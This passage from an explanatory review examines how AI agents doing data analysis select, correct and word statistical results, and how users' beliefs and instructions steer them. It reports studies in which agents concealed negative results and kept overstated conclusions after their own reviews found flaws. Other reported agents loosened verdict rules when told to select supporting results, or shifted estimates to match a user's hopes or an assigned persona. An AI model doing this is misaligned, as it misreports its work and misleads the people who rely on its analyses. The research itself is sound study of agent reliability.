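Sonnet may have behaved this way partly because it recognised the famous dataset, which it named in 19% of replays. When the researchers disguised the data, it named the source less often (11%) but still showed no measurable selection. But it led with a false significant finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials. A model's good behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another, so checking whether an agent selected a particular result requires testing it on that task.

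### Why an agent's own correction falls short

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked, as Claude did when Kucharski challenged it. In the simulated trials, Gunsilius and colleagues examined the reports that led with a false significant finding.

| Agent | Typical number of tests stated | Corrected the main finding | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
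|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

These corrections helped somewhat, since more than half of the Claude reports in the table warned in the opening (the first 800 characters) that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance. Most GPT reports gave no such warning there. The agents also had to return a single p-value in a separate results file, and they always gave an uncorrected one. Anyone who collected results from these files would have missed the corrections.

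A deeper problem is deciding which tests to count. A Bonferroni correction limits false positives only if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis they might have reported. Agents instead count the tests they happened to run. For the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, the model's count ranged from 6 to 194. When the researchers shuffled which restaurants were labelled as being in New Jersey, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

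The 26 tests also left out analyses that the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. Across its replays, GPT-6.1-Sol reported 129 different analyses. Multiplying 0.027 by 129 gives more than 1, so correcting for a list long enough to be valid would leave no evidence for the finding. The replay correction gives 0.053 because it depends only on how strongly the result influenced the choice of this one analysis. An analyst that runs 26 tests but would have reported the same one whatever the results needs no correction for that report.

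Correcting for the number of tests can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment in which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Under the agent's corrections, 30 real effects remained significant, compared with 39 under a correction for how the agent selected its results. Among findings with similar p-values, some remained significant only because the agent had not corrected them.

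### What the correction takes for granted

The replay correction is valid only under several assumptions, and some are demanding:

- **Truthful reporting.** This is the "Trust your agent" assumption. For the GPT models' restaurant analyses, Gunsilius and colleagues relaxed it slightly by having GPT-6.1-Sol judge the matches as a separate reviewer.
- **A fixed prompt.** The user must not reword the request after seeing results.
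- **Independent sampling units.** The researcher must be able to divide the data into units that do not depend on one another, such as participants, restaurants or whole countries. In a series of daily prices, each day depends on the days before it, so the method does not yet cover the market questions that Gao and Xiao gave their agents.
- **Stable selection.** The agent must respond to results in a small subsample much as it does in the full dataset, or at least select no less strongly there.

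Stable selection is the hardest of these to check. A modest difference between men and women might be visible in 2,000 records and lead the agent to focus on women, but be hard to tell from noise in 200. The replays would then underestimate the selection, and running more of them would not help. The mathematical proof requires the subsamples to become a negligible share of the dataset as it grows. They were a tenth of the data in the simulations but more than a third in the immigration and restaurant applications, so the support for the corrected values is weaker in those applications.

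When replayed, the agent must also pick the original analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" can lead to so many different analyses that almost no replay repeats the original. A narrower request makes repeats more likely, and a fully specified one, as in preregistration, removes the need for a correction.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the method corrects only the p-value. If an agent tends to report effects that look large, its reported estimates will usually be too large, and the correction leaves them unchanged. The method also cannot repair an invalid standard error, such as one that ignores the grouping of pupils in schools. It requires hundreds or thousands of agent runs with the original model, harness and settings, so a reader who has only the report cannot apply it.

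### P-values in papers written by agents

Without replays, a reader can still look for signs of selection across a large set of reports. A common sign is bunching, where unusually many p-values fall just below 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues found clear bunching in the p-values that GPT-6-Luna reported in nearly 3,000 restaurant replays. They traced most of it to the agent's search for a better specification, including its choice among measures of employment.

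Human researchers produce the same pattern. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*) found significant bunching of results near the threshold for statistical significance in manuscripts first submitted to a journal, so the journal's preference for significant results cannot fully explain the pattern. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without review, but peer review overall had little effect on the distribution of results.

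There are now enough papers written entirely by agents to run the same kind of test on them. *Claude Code 35*, a post listed by Digital Humanities Now, examines the question in 651 papers from the Social Catalyst Lab's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project. The agents used real data to estimate the effects of policies, with no human guidance. The project enters their papers in a tournament against papers by people, and the tournament could reward striking results.

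Bunching in such a collection would be evidence of searching, but its absence would not show that the agents hadn't searched. The statistics blog Data Colada distinguishes "slow" from "fast" p-hacking, where p-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant. An analyst that gradually adjusts one regression might move its p-value from 0.07 to 0.06 to 0.048 and stop, and many such searches would produce a cluster of results just below 0.05. If the analyst switches between unrelated outcomes instead, the p-value changes much more from one test to the next. When there is no effect, the p-values of two independent tests differ by 0.33 on average, and the first one below 0.05 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. The restaurant task lent itself to slow searching because the measures of employment overlap. In a trial with nine outcomes, an agent can search fast and leave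 no bunching.

Readers also can't judge from the quality of an explanation whether a result was picked from a search. Penn State describes a project in which researchers mined financial data for signals that predict returns, then had Claude Opus 4.1 write papers about 95 of them. For each signal, the model produced four complete manuscripts, each with a different hypothesis and a theory to explain the same result. A reader who saw one of the 380 papers would find a hypothesis that fitted the data well, because the model had written it after the search.

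## Turning estimates into a verdict and a report

Someone who commissions an analysis usually acts on a conclusion such as "the programme worked", not on the coefficients. The analyst has to decide what conclusion the final estimates support and how to word it, and two analysts with identical estimates can write opposite conclusions.

### Six estimates and three verdicts

Suppose a city gives tutoring places by lottery to 800 of 1,600 pupils, and an AI analyst estimates the effect on six outcomes. It expresses each effect in standard deviations, so every estimate has a standard error of 0.05.

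| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Reading | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Science | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Attendance | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Homework | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 | 0.32 |

To say whether tutoring helped, the analyst needs a verdict rule, which turns a set of estimates into "supported" or "not supported". The maths result is enough to support the claim if the rule requires one significant improvement, but not if it requires four out of six. The analyst could also average the six outcomes into one index, which gives an effect of 0.03. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, the confidence interval for that average runs from −0.01 to 0.07. If the city thinks an average gain below 0.05 is not worth the money, the question stays open, because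 the interval includes both zero and gains worth paying for.

The rules also differ in how often they would mislead the city:

| Rule for "tutoring helped" | Verdict here | Chance of "supported" if tutoring does nothing | Chance of "supported" if it raises every outcome by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one significant improvement | Supported | 14% | 99% |
| At least four significant improvements | Not supported | Under 0.01% | 37% |
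| Interval for the average lies above zero | Undecided | 2.5% | Over 99% |

The average looks like the best rule here, but if tutoring improved only maths, by 0.12, the true average effect would be 0.02, and the rule would miss it about five times out of six. The right rule depends on whether the city wants to know if tutoring helps with anything, with most things or on average. An analyst who picks the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore defend almost any verdict on this table.

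### Relative changes, baselines and omitted results

An analyst can make the same verdict sound impressive or trivial. If 4% of untutored pupils and 3% of tutored pupils fail an exam, the analyst can report that tutoring cut failures by a quarter, that it cut them by one percentage point, or that it raised the pass rate by about 1%. All three are correct, but the second makes it easiest to see that the city must tutor 100 pupils to prevent one failure. The analyst can also choose the baseline. If the failure rate was 2% two years ago, 4% last year and 3% now, the analyst can report a 25% fall since last year or a 50% rise over two years.

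When an analyst compares methods, the baseline is the rival method. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling demand beat a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% at the top of the abstract.

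Fei and colleagues had eight combinations of model and harness attempt 100 research tasks each, then had an AI judge compare the reports with the agents' files. The judge found exaggerated claims with concealed negative results in 78.1% of the 800 runs. In 82.5%, the agent had identified a serious flaw when reviewing its own work but kept the conclusion. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts in a comparison covering 50 of the runs, but they don't report agreement separately for each type of failure, so the individual percentages could be quite inaccurate.

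In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 several days on each of two unpublished research questions, then read the code and the raw model calls. The researchers found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative findings when the evidence didn't support them. They responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats, and a human expert described one of the resulting papers as "dense and heavily hedged". The long schedule and repeated reviews may explain why these agents were more candid than most of those in the larger study.

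A correct number can also end up under the wrong label. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents against the agents' own files. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five used a real number from a different experiment, metric or run. In the tutoring report, an example would be printing the maths estimate as the effect on reading. A reader who searched the output for "0.12" would find it and be wrongly reassured.

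### How wording affects readers

Medical researchers use the word spin for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not the authors intend it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from a breast cancer trial. The main outcome was the time until the disease progressed. Patients on treatment A progressed at 0.92 times the rate of patients on treatment B, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The published abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B. Researchers rewrote the abstract to remove the spin, and their version concluded that A was "not more effective". The interval is compatible with anything from 26% slower progression to 14% faster, so strictly the trial established neither conclusion. The rewritten version also included the time until treatment failed, which the published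 abstract had left out and which did not differ significantly between the treatments.

Spin is common when the main result is disappointing. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts from 93 reports of heart trials whose main outcome was not significant. In their results sections, 13 abstracts focused on a significant secondary outcome, ten on a subgroup and eight on a change within one group of patients, who might have improved without the treatment. An analyst with the tutoring table would do the same by opening the report with maths.

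*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of spin on 900 people, mostly patients. Each person read one news story about a drug, either with its original spin or rewritten without it, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. For stories about late-stage trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The difference was 1.8 points for early human trials and 1.7 points for laboratory or animal studies. The rewritten stories also added cautions, such as how few drugs tested on animals win approval, so the experiment measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding cautions.

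Expertise seems to reduce the effect of spin but does not remove it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin, even though they judged those trials less rigorous. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller partly because abstracts, unlike most news stories, give the design, sample size and estimates. If so, an AI analyst's report should be less misleading when the main sentence appears next to its estimate and interval.

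People who pass on a result often keep the spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found spin in 17 of 41 abstracts, and in 16 of those cases both the press release and the news coverage repeated it.

### Summaries written by language models

Language models now do much of this passing on, and the 22 that Yun and colleagues tested were more easily swayed by spin than the cancer researchers. Each model read 30 trial abstracts with spin and 30 matching ones without it. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than the researchers' 0.71 points. The models also wrote plain-language summaries, which three of them then rated. Summaries of the abstracts with spin scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, but spin also swayed these three models, so people might have seen a smaller difference. Asked directly whether an abstract contained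 spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. A model that repeats spin in a summary may still be able to point it out on request.

Summaries can also overstate a finding that the source states carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries replaced a stated number or share of people with a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, "Tutored pupils in this trial scored higher in maths" might become "tutoring improves maths", and then "schools should offer tutoring". For medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries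 as in summaries by human experts.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not help, and in the main comparison it was linked to more broad claims. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 69% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the Claude models did so in at most 20%. These rates count even a change of tense as broadening, so they include some harmless edits, and all ten models are now old. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models may broaden claims because they rate sweeping statements as more credible than people do.

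Uncertainty is easy to lose in the same way. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI writing tools but does not prove one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites separate findings that models tend to give decisive answers and use hedging words inconsistently, so a "probably" in an AI analyst's report conveys uncertainty less reliably than an interval would.

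### Twenty neutral runs

In these studies, the wording is hard to separate from the results because each report contains its own selection of results. Alizadeh and colleagues measured estimates and verdicts separately in the neutral runs of Claude Code and Codex on the immigration data. In each run, the agent first wrote a plan of up to 750 words without running any analysis. It then carried out the plan and gave a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable" on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

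| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

(The percentages give every team and run equal weight.)

Claude Code concluded "support" in two runs and Codex in three. By Alizadeh and colleagues' count, 8 of 72 human teams had reached that conclusion. The share was higher in the original study, which counted separate conclusions. The agents' verdicts fit their estimates, but the instructions may also have contributed to them. The instructions included an earlier study's finding of no general effect and the goal of testing whether this null finding was robust.

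A different verdict rule could have reversed many of these conclusions. Claude Code typically produced more than 50 estimates per run, and about a fifth of all its estimates were significantly negative. If one significantly negative estimate were enough to support the hypothesis, most of its runs would probably have supported it.

### A stated belief and an instruction to select

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the 20 runs twice, each time with a different addition to the prompt. In the first set, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In the second, they told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis.

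| | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, runs concluding "support" | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code, plans with a verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Codex, runs concluding "support" | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex, plans with a verdict rule | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

(Another passage in the paper gives 12 and 11 for Claude Code's first two counts of plans.)

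The stated belief changed some methods but not the results. Claude Code tended to add countries such as Italy and Austria, and Codex tended to add controls, though no single shift was statistically detectable. Both agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The small rises in "support" could be chance. In one Claude Code run, however, the agent stopped counting significant results and instead counted estimates with the expected sign. This looser rule produced "support" at exactly p = 0.050.

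By contrast, the instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the share of its verdicts that were "support" rose from 10% to 90%. Someone who checked only the full set of estimates would have concluded that the instruction did almost nothing. Codex's significantly negative estimates rose from 23% to 25% and its significantly positive ones fell from 16% to 5%, while its verdicts changed little.

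Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to plans that left out the verdict rule. Under a typical rule in the neutral plans, the verdict was "support" if at least four of the six survey questions gave a negative estimate with p < 0.05. Six neutral plans had a counting rule like this, but only two plans did after the instruction to select. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. After the instruction to select, at least ten of the 12 runs whose plans had no rule ended in "support", compared with two of nine under neutral instructions.

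Judging by their own counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Only three more plans lacked a rule than before, but 16 more runs ended in "support". Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 had no rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. Codex reached "support" only five times, even though 17 of its 20 plans had no rule. A missing rule lets the agent choose a convenient verdict, but whether it does so depends on the model and its instructions.

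In three runs, Claude Code altered a rule rather than omitting it. One run adopted a new rule after the results were in and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates came from the same countries and overlapping groups of respondents and so tend to move together. In another run, the main specification called for a combined index, which was not significant, and the agent switched to a looser count. In the third, it treated p = 0.10 as good enough.

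Codex never loosened its significance threshold, but five runs, up from one, counted the hypothesis as supported if either the share of immigrants or yearly migration had a significantly negative coefficient. If the two tests are independent, accepting either result roughly doubles the chance of false support.

### What a rule written in advance would change

The researchers' instructions listed what each plan had to contain, from the choice of countries to sensitivity analyses, but did not ask for a verdict rule. The researchers could have supplied one themselves, such as "support only if at least four of the six questions give a negative estimate with p < 0.05". That rule would have replaced the three improvised ones. Claude Code's estimates were nearly the same with and without the instruction to select, so the rule should also have produced similar verdicts in both cases. Nobody has tested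 this on these agents, and an agent under pressure to find support might ignore the rule. But the person who requested the analysis could still apply it to the six estimates without relying on the agent's conclusion.

The rule would have to specify the estimates as well as the threshold. With 50 estimates to choose from, an agent told to find support could pick six that pass. The overall distribution would not change, since it includes every estimate the agent reported, not just the ones behind the verdict. A rule that the agent writes for itself after reading a slanted request offers much less protection, as the eight Claude Code plans with a rule show.

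Twenty runs are enough to establish that the instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for its rate of "support" is roughly 1% to 32% under neutral instructions and 68% to 99% under the instruction to select. But twenty runs are too few to show that the stated belief had no effect, since the change from two "support" verdicts to five is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 40 percentage points. The figures also depend on hand-coding. An automated text search in the same paper classed most of the neutral estimates as coming from runs that supported the hypothesis, perhaps because it matched the word "support" in "lack of support".

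It is easy to reach a biased verdict with the immigration data, because the effects are close to zero and some results are significant in each direction. If all six questions had shown a large negative effect, every reasonable rule would have given the same answer, and an instruction to select supporting results could have changed little. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents, whose models now have newer versions, and used one wording of each instruction. The human teams were never told to select supporting results, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have resisted that instruction better than Claude Code did.

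## Steering the analyst through beliefs and instructions

The user's request stays in an AI analyst's context throughout the analysis, so a belief stated in it can affect every step. If the request includes the words "we are confident that the programme works", they can influence which records the model keeps, which controls it adds and which result it puts in the summary.

Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) suggests that training contributes to it, because people rate a model's answers and may prefer the ones that match their expectations. Sycophancy usually appears as agreement in conversation, but in a data analysis it can affect the choice of method, which is harder to notice.

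Suppose the head teacher with twelve pupils mentions that she is sure the tutoring helped. The agent compares summer scores and finds a difference of 4 points (p = 0.57). It then notices that the groups started at different levels, controls for the autumn score, gets 9 points (p = 0.03) and stops. If she had called the tutoring a waste of money, the agent might also have left out the pupil who came to only two sessions, which gives 7.9 points (p = 0.06). A statistician could defend each step, and the head teacher's belief affected only when the agent stopped.

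Uneven stopping can have a large effect. For example, two agents might study a question on which any sound analysis is equally likely to come out positive or negative. One agent runs a second, independent analysis only if its first result is negative, and reports its latest result. It reports a positive result 75% of the time. The other runs a second analysis only if its first result is positive, and reports a positive result 25% of the time. This difference of 50 percentage points comes entirely from their stopping rules, since their first analyses are equally likely to be positive.

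### Opposed beliefs about four questions

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts opposed beliefs and recorded everything the analysts tried. The study used four questions on which human researchers have disagreed.

| Question | Data | Opposed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | Surveys of about 152,000 people, 1985 to 2016 | Against or for immigration |
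| Does coffee affect health? | US health survey of adults, 2013 to 2023 | Coffee is harmful or beneficial |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high-school students, 2019 to 2023 | There is an effect or there isn't |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a microbiome project | There is an effect or there isn't |

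Each agent received a persona, a short description of who it should be. The anti-immigration persona, for example, was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and worried about the cost to welfare systems. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a desired result. Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, for a total of 160. They ran on Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model.

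The agent worked in ten rounds. In each, it fitted ten statistical models and saved the results, which it could consult when designing the next ten. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues then excluded the reports in which an AI reviewer found a major methodological error, which left 137 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposed personas reported different results on average. Pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while anti-immigration agents tended to find that it lowers support. The gap between their average estimates was 0.020. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams with opposed views at 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

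That percentage is uncertain because the human benchmark is uncertain. Miao and colleagues sorted 42 human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, whereas Borjas and Breznau had sorted them by their views on immigration laws. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that the human data show any effect of ideology. The units may also differ, because the agents calculated the change in support for each extra percentage point of immigrants, while the published human estimates are in standardised units. The gap between the two sets of agents doesn't depend on the human benchmark.

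Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which breaks any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still disagreed by 0.008, a highly statistically significant gap.

The agents differed even more in how certain their results looked. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. The two sides' average Z-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Each report took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 to produce, and a reader with one from each side would often have seen two findings that looked certain but contradicted each other.

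The gap was similar when Codex with GPT-5.4 did the analysis, so it is not specific to one company's agent. It was also similar when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share on a combined welfare score. The persona still affected the results because the agents could choose the countries, years, controls and type of model.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposed personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily as the agents read their results and decided what to try next. It widened again at the end, when the agents tended to pick a main finding that fitted their persona better than their average result from round ten did. Both the search and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

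The choice of immigration measure shows how the search varied with the agents' stance. Among the models that passed review, after adjustment for other choices, those that used yearly migration had about five times the odds of a positive result, and those that used the share of foreign-born residents had about a ninth of the odds. The odds of using yearly migration were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Borjas and Breznau traced part of the gap between human teams to the same choice. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues recorded, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it.

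Two agents fitted almost the same simple regression and got almost the same slightly negative estimates, but they commented on them differently in the logs. The anti-immigration agent recorded a "consistently negative" effect and noted that this meant less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent described "small, mostly negative and non-significant effects", wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", and planned to add fixed effects for country and survey year.

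The pro-immigration agent's objection was sound, because countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways and fixed effects are a standard remedy. Country fixed effects did not favour its side either, since models that included them were somewhat less likely to give a positive result. But the objection applied equally to the other agent's regression, and that agent accepted the estimate as evidence. Someone who read only the pro-immigration agent's log would see a careful analyst, and would have to compare the two logs to see the bias.

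### Instructions to look for support

Users sometimes go beyond stating a belief and ask for evidence that supports it. Bertran and colleagues compared the two in 4,946 runs with four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3). They used three datasets, which were the election surveys, the football data and a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers need for a task. The prompt always named the estimand and came in five versions. Three were neutral, sceptical and confident about the hypothesis, and the other two told the model to look for support for it, one much more forcefully than the other.

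Agents declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the most forceful instruction than under the sceptical version. The difference was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial, and most of it came from the instructions to look for support. Agents told that the hypothesis was probably true differed only modestly from those told it was probably false.

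Bertran and colleagues also had a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run. It read the full log as well as the report, and checked for invented results, the wrong estimand, missing measures of uncertainty and similar failures. The auditor passed 67% of the runs.

| Attitude in the prompt | Runs rejected, all models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
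| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Confident | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Look for support | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Look for support, more forceful | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor mentioned overstated conclusions and searches through specifications far more often in its comments on runs with instructions to look for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between the five versions but did not eliminate them.

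The auditor still passed 43% of the most strongly steered runs, so a user who repeated the request would get one past it after 2.3 attempts on average. In just under 1% of runs, the analyst confused the direction of the effect, for example by declaring support when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not catch these mistakes consistently, so the researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared signs. The auditor was also the same model as one of the analysts, Sonnet, so Sonnet's low rejection rate under neutral instructions could reflect either better work or lenient auditing.

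In a study published in February 2026, Samuel Asher and colleagues put a similar question to Claude Code and Codex in 640 sessions. Miao and colleagues report that ordinary requests, and requests that only hinted at a direction, shifted the estimates modestly, while explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them. They describe this outcome as close to that of Bertran and colleagues.

### When the user wants a particular answer

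In these experiments nobody knows the right answer, so a shift towards the user's view could be a shift towards the truth. Allen and Peterson removed this ambiguity by inventing the data. Their file covered monthly prices in six departments of 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in price rises of 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and none in the other three departments. The rises set in gradually, and by the end of the period they averaged about 4.2% across all six departments. A correct analysis that pools all departments and all months after the merger therefore gives only about 2%.

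The researchers asked 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The request was neutral in one version, in another the user said they hoped to show a rise, and in a third the user said they hoped to show no rise. With repeats, and a second file in which shops replaced the hospitals, this produced 2,160 responses.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often changed their estimates the most when the user hoped for no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave sharply lower estimates. When the user hoped for a rise, the most accurate models generally gave higher estimates. Newer models tended to give more accurate but less stable estimates.

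Allen and Peterson suggest why a more skilled analyst might be less stable. It can switch between several defensible methods, which an analyst that knows only one method cannot do, and it may also be better at working out what the user wants. They also take seriously the opposite argument, that a skilled analyst should be better at telling evidence from pressure. Their results favour the first argument for the models they tested.

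However, some of the pattern may come from how they measured instability, which was the proportion of the neutral estimate that disappeared when the user hoped for no effect. A model that finds no effect under the neutral request looks perfectly stable because there is no effect to disappear. The two files also pose the same statistical problem under different labels, so the second file rules out a reaction to the topic of health care but doesn't show that the trade-off would appear in another kind of analysis.

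One could also object that a helpful assistant should take the user's aims into account. Allen and Peterson reply that it can do so in the presentation, by adding caveats or suggesting other analyses, without changing the estimate to suit the user.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a related gap outside data analysis, between what models judge and what they report. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6-Astra had to judge whether anyone had already studied them, it correctly classed 98% as open, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. That share rose to 95% when Zyskind assembled the answers from the model's separate judgements instead of letting it write freely. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had larger gaps. Zyskind did not press the models towards an answer, so this is at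 most a parallel to sycophancy, but it suggests that a model can judge the evidence correctly and still write a misleading report.

### Rewording the request

A user can also steer the analysis without pressuring the model. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe a researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the output matches a hypothesis, and compare this to p-hacking. If the final prompt is neutral, the report gives no sign of the earlier attempts.

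A user can also get a preferred answer without rewording the request, because the same request can give different answers. In the neutral runs on the immigration data, Claude Code concluded "support" in two of 20. At that rate, a user who repeated the neutral request until a run concluded "support" would need ten runs on average. If each run cost as much and took as long as those of Miao and colleagues, ten runs would cost about $17 and take about two and a half hours of computing. The agent in the chosen run would have done nothing wrong, so its log would show no misconduct.

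Kosch and Feger conclude that researchers should avoid language models for most data analysis, mainly because the output varies with the prompt's wording and cannot be reproduced. This objection is stronger against a model that reads interviews and names the themes itself than against an AI analyst that writes code, because anyone can rerun the code. Their other complaint, that nobody records the prompts that failed, applies to both. They recommend documenting the whole sequence of prompts, and Bertran and colleagues likewise want researchers to disclose the exact prompts along with code and data.

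### Why a belief mattered in one study and hardly at all in another

Most of the evidence suggests that explicit instructions can steer an AI analyst's results, although Codex resisted them in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. The evidence on beliefs conflicts. A belief affected the results strongly in one study, modestly in another and barely in the third.

| Study | Models | Search before reporting | What the researchers compared | Effect of a belief |
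|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | 100 models in ten rounds, compulsory | One estimate that the agent picked from 100 | Clear gap on all four questions |
| Bertran and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Up to the agent | Verdict on a named estimand | Modest |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Written plan, then analysis | All estimates, and the verdict | Almost none on the estimates |

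The difference in models is probably not the main reason, since GPT-5.4, which showed the gap, and GPT-5.5, which did not, are neighbouring versions from the same company. However, a change in training between them could still have mattered, and no model appears in more than one of the three studies.

Compulsory search is a better candidate. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary the outcome, the measure of exposure, the sample, the controls and three other choices, and pointed out that different controls can change the sign of the result. Most users would not give an analyst such instructions. The near-zero gap in round one is direct evidence that search matters, since an experiment that ended there would have found almost no difference between the average results. It might still have found a difference between the reported results, because the round-one figure is an average over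 ten models, and an agent that had to choose one of them could have chosen a convenient one.

The studies also differ in how much choice the agents had. When an agent reports only one estimate out of 100, its belief can influence which one it chooses. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates their agents reported, which dilutes the effect of any such choice, and the agents wrote a plan before seeing any results. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, but doing so did not remove the gap when Miao and colleagues tried it.

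The beliefs were not equally strong either. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the personas also told the agents to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered. Each of the ten rounds then began with a reminder to "recall your perspective", so these agents are not directly comparable to agents that read their view only once.

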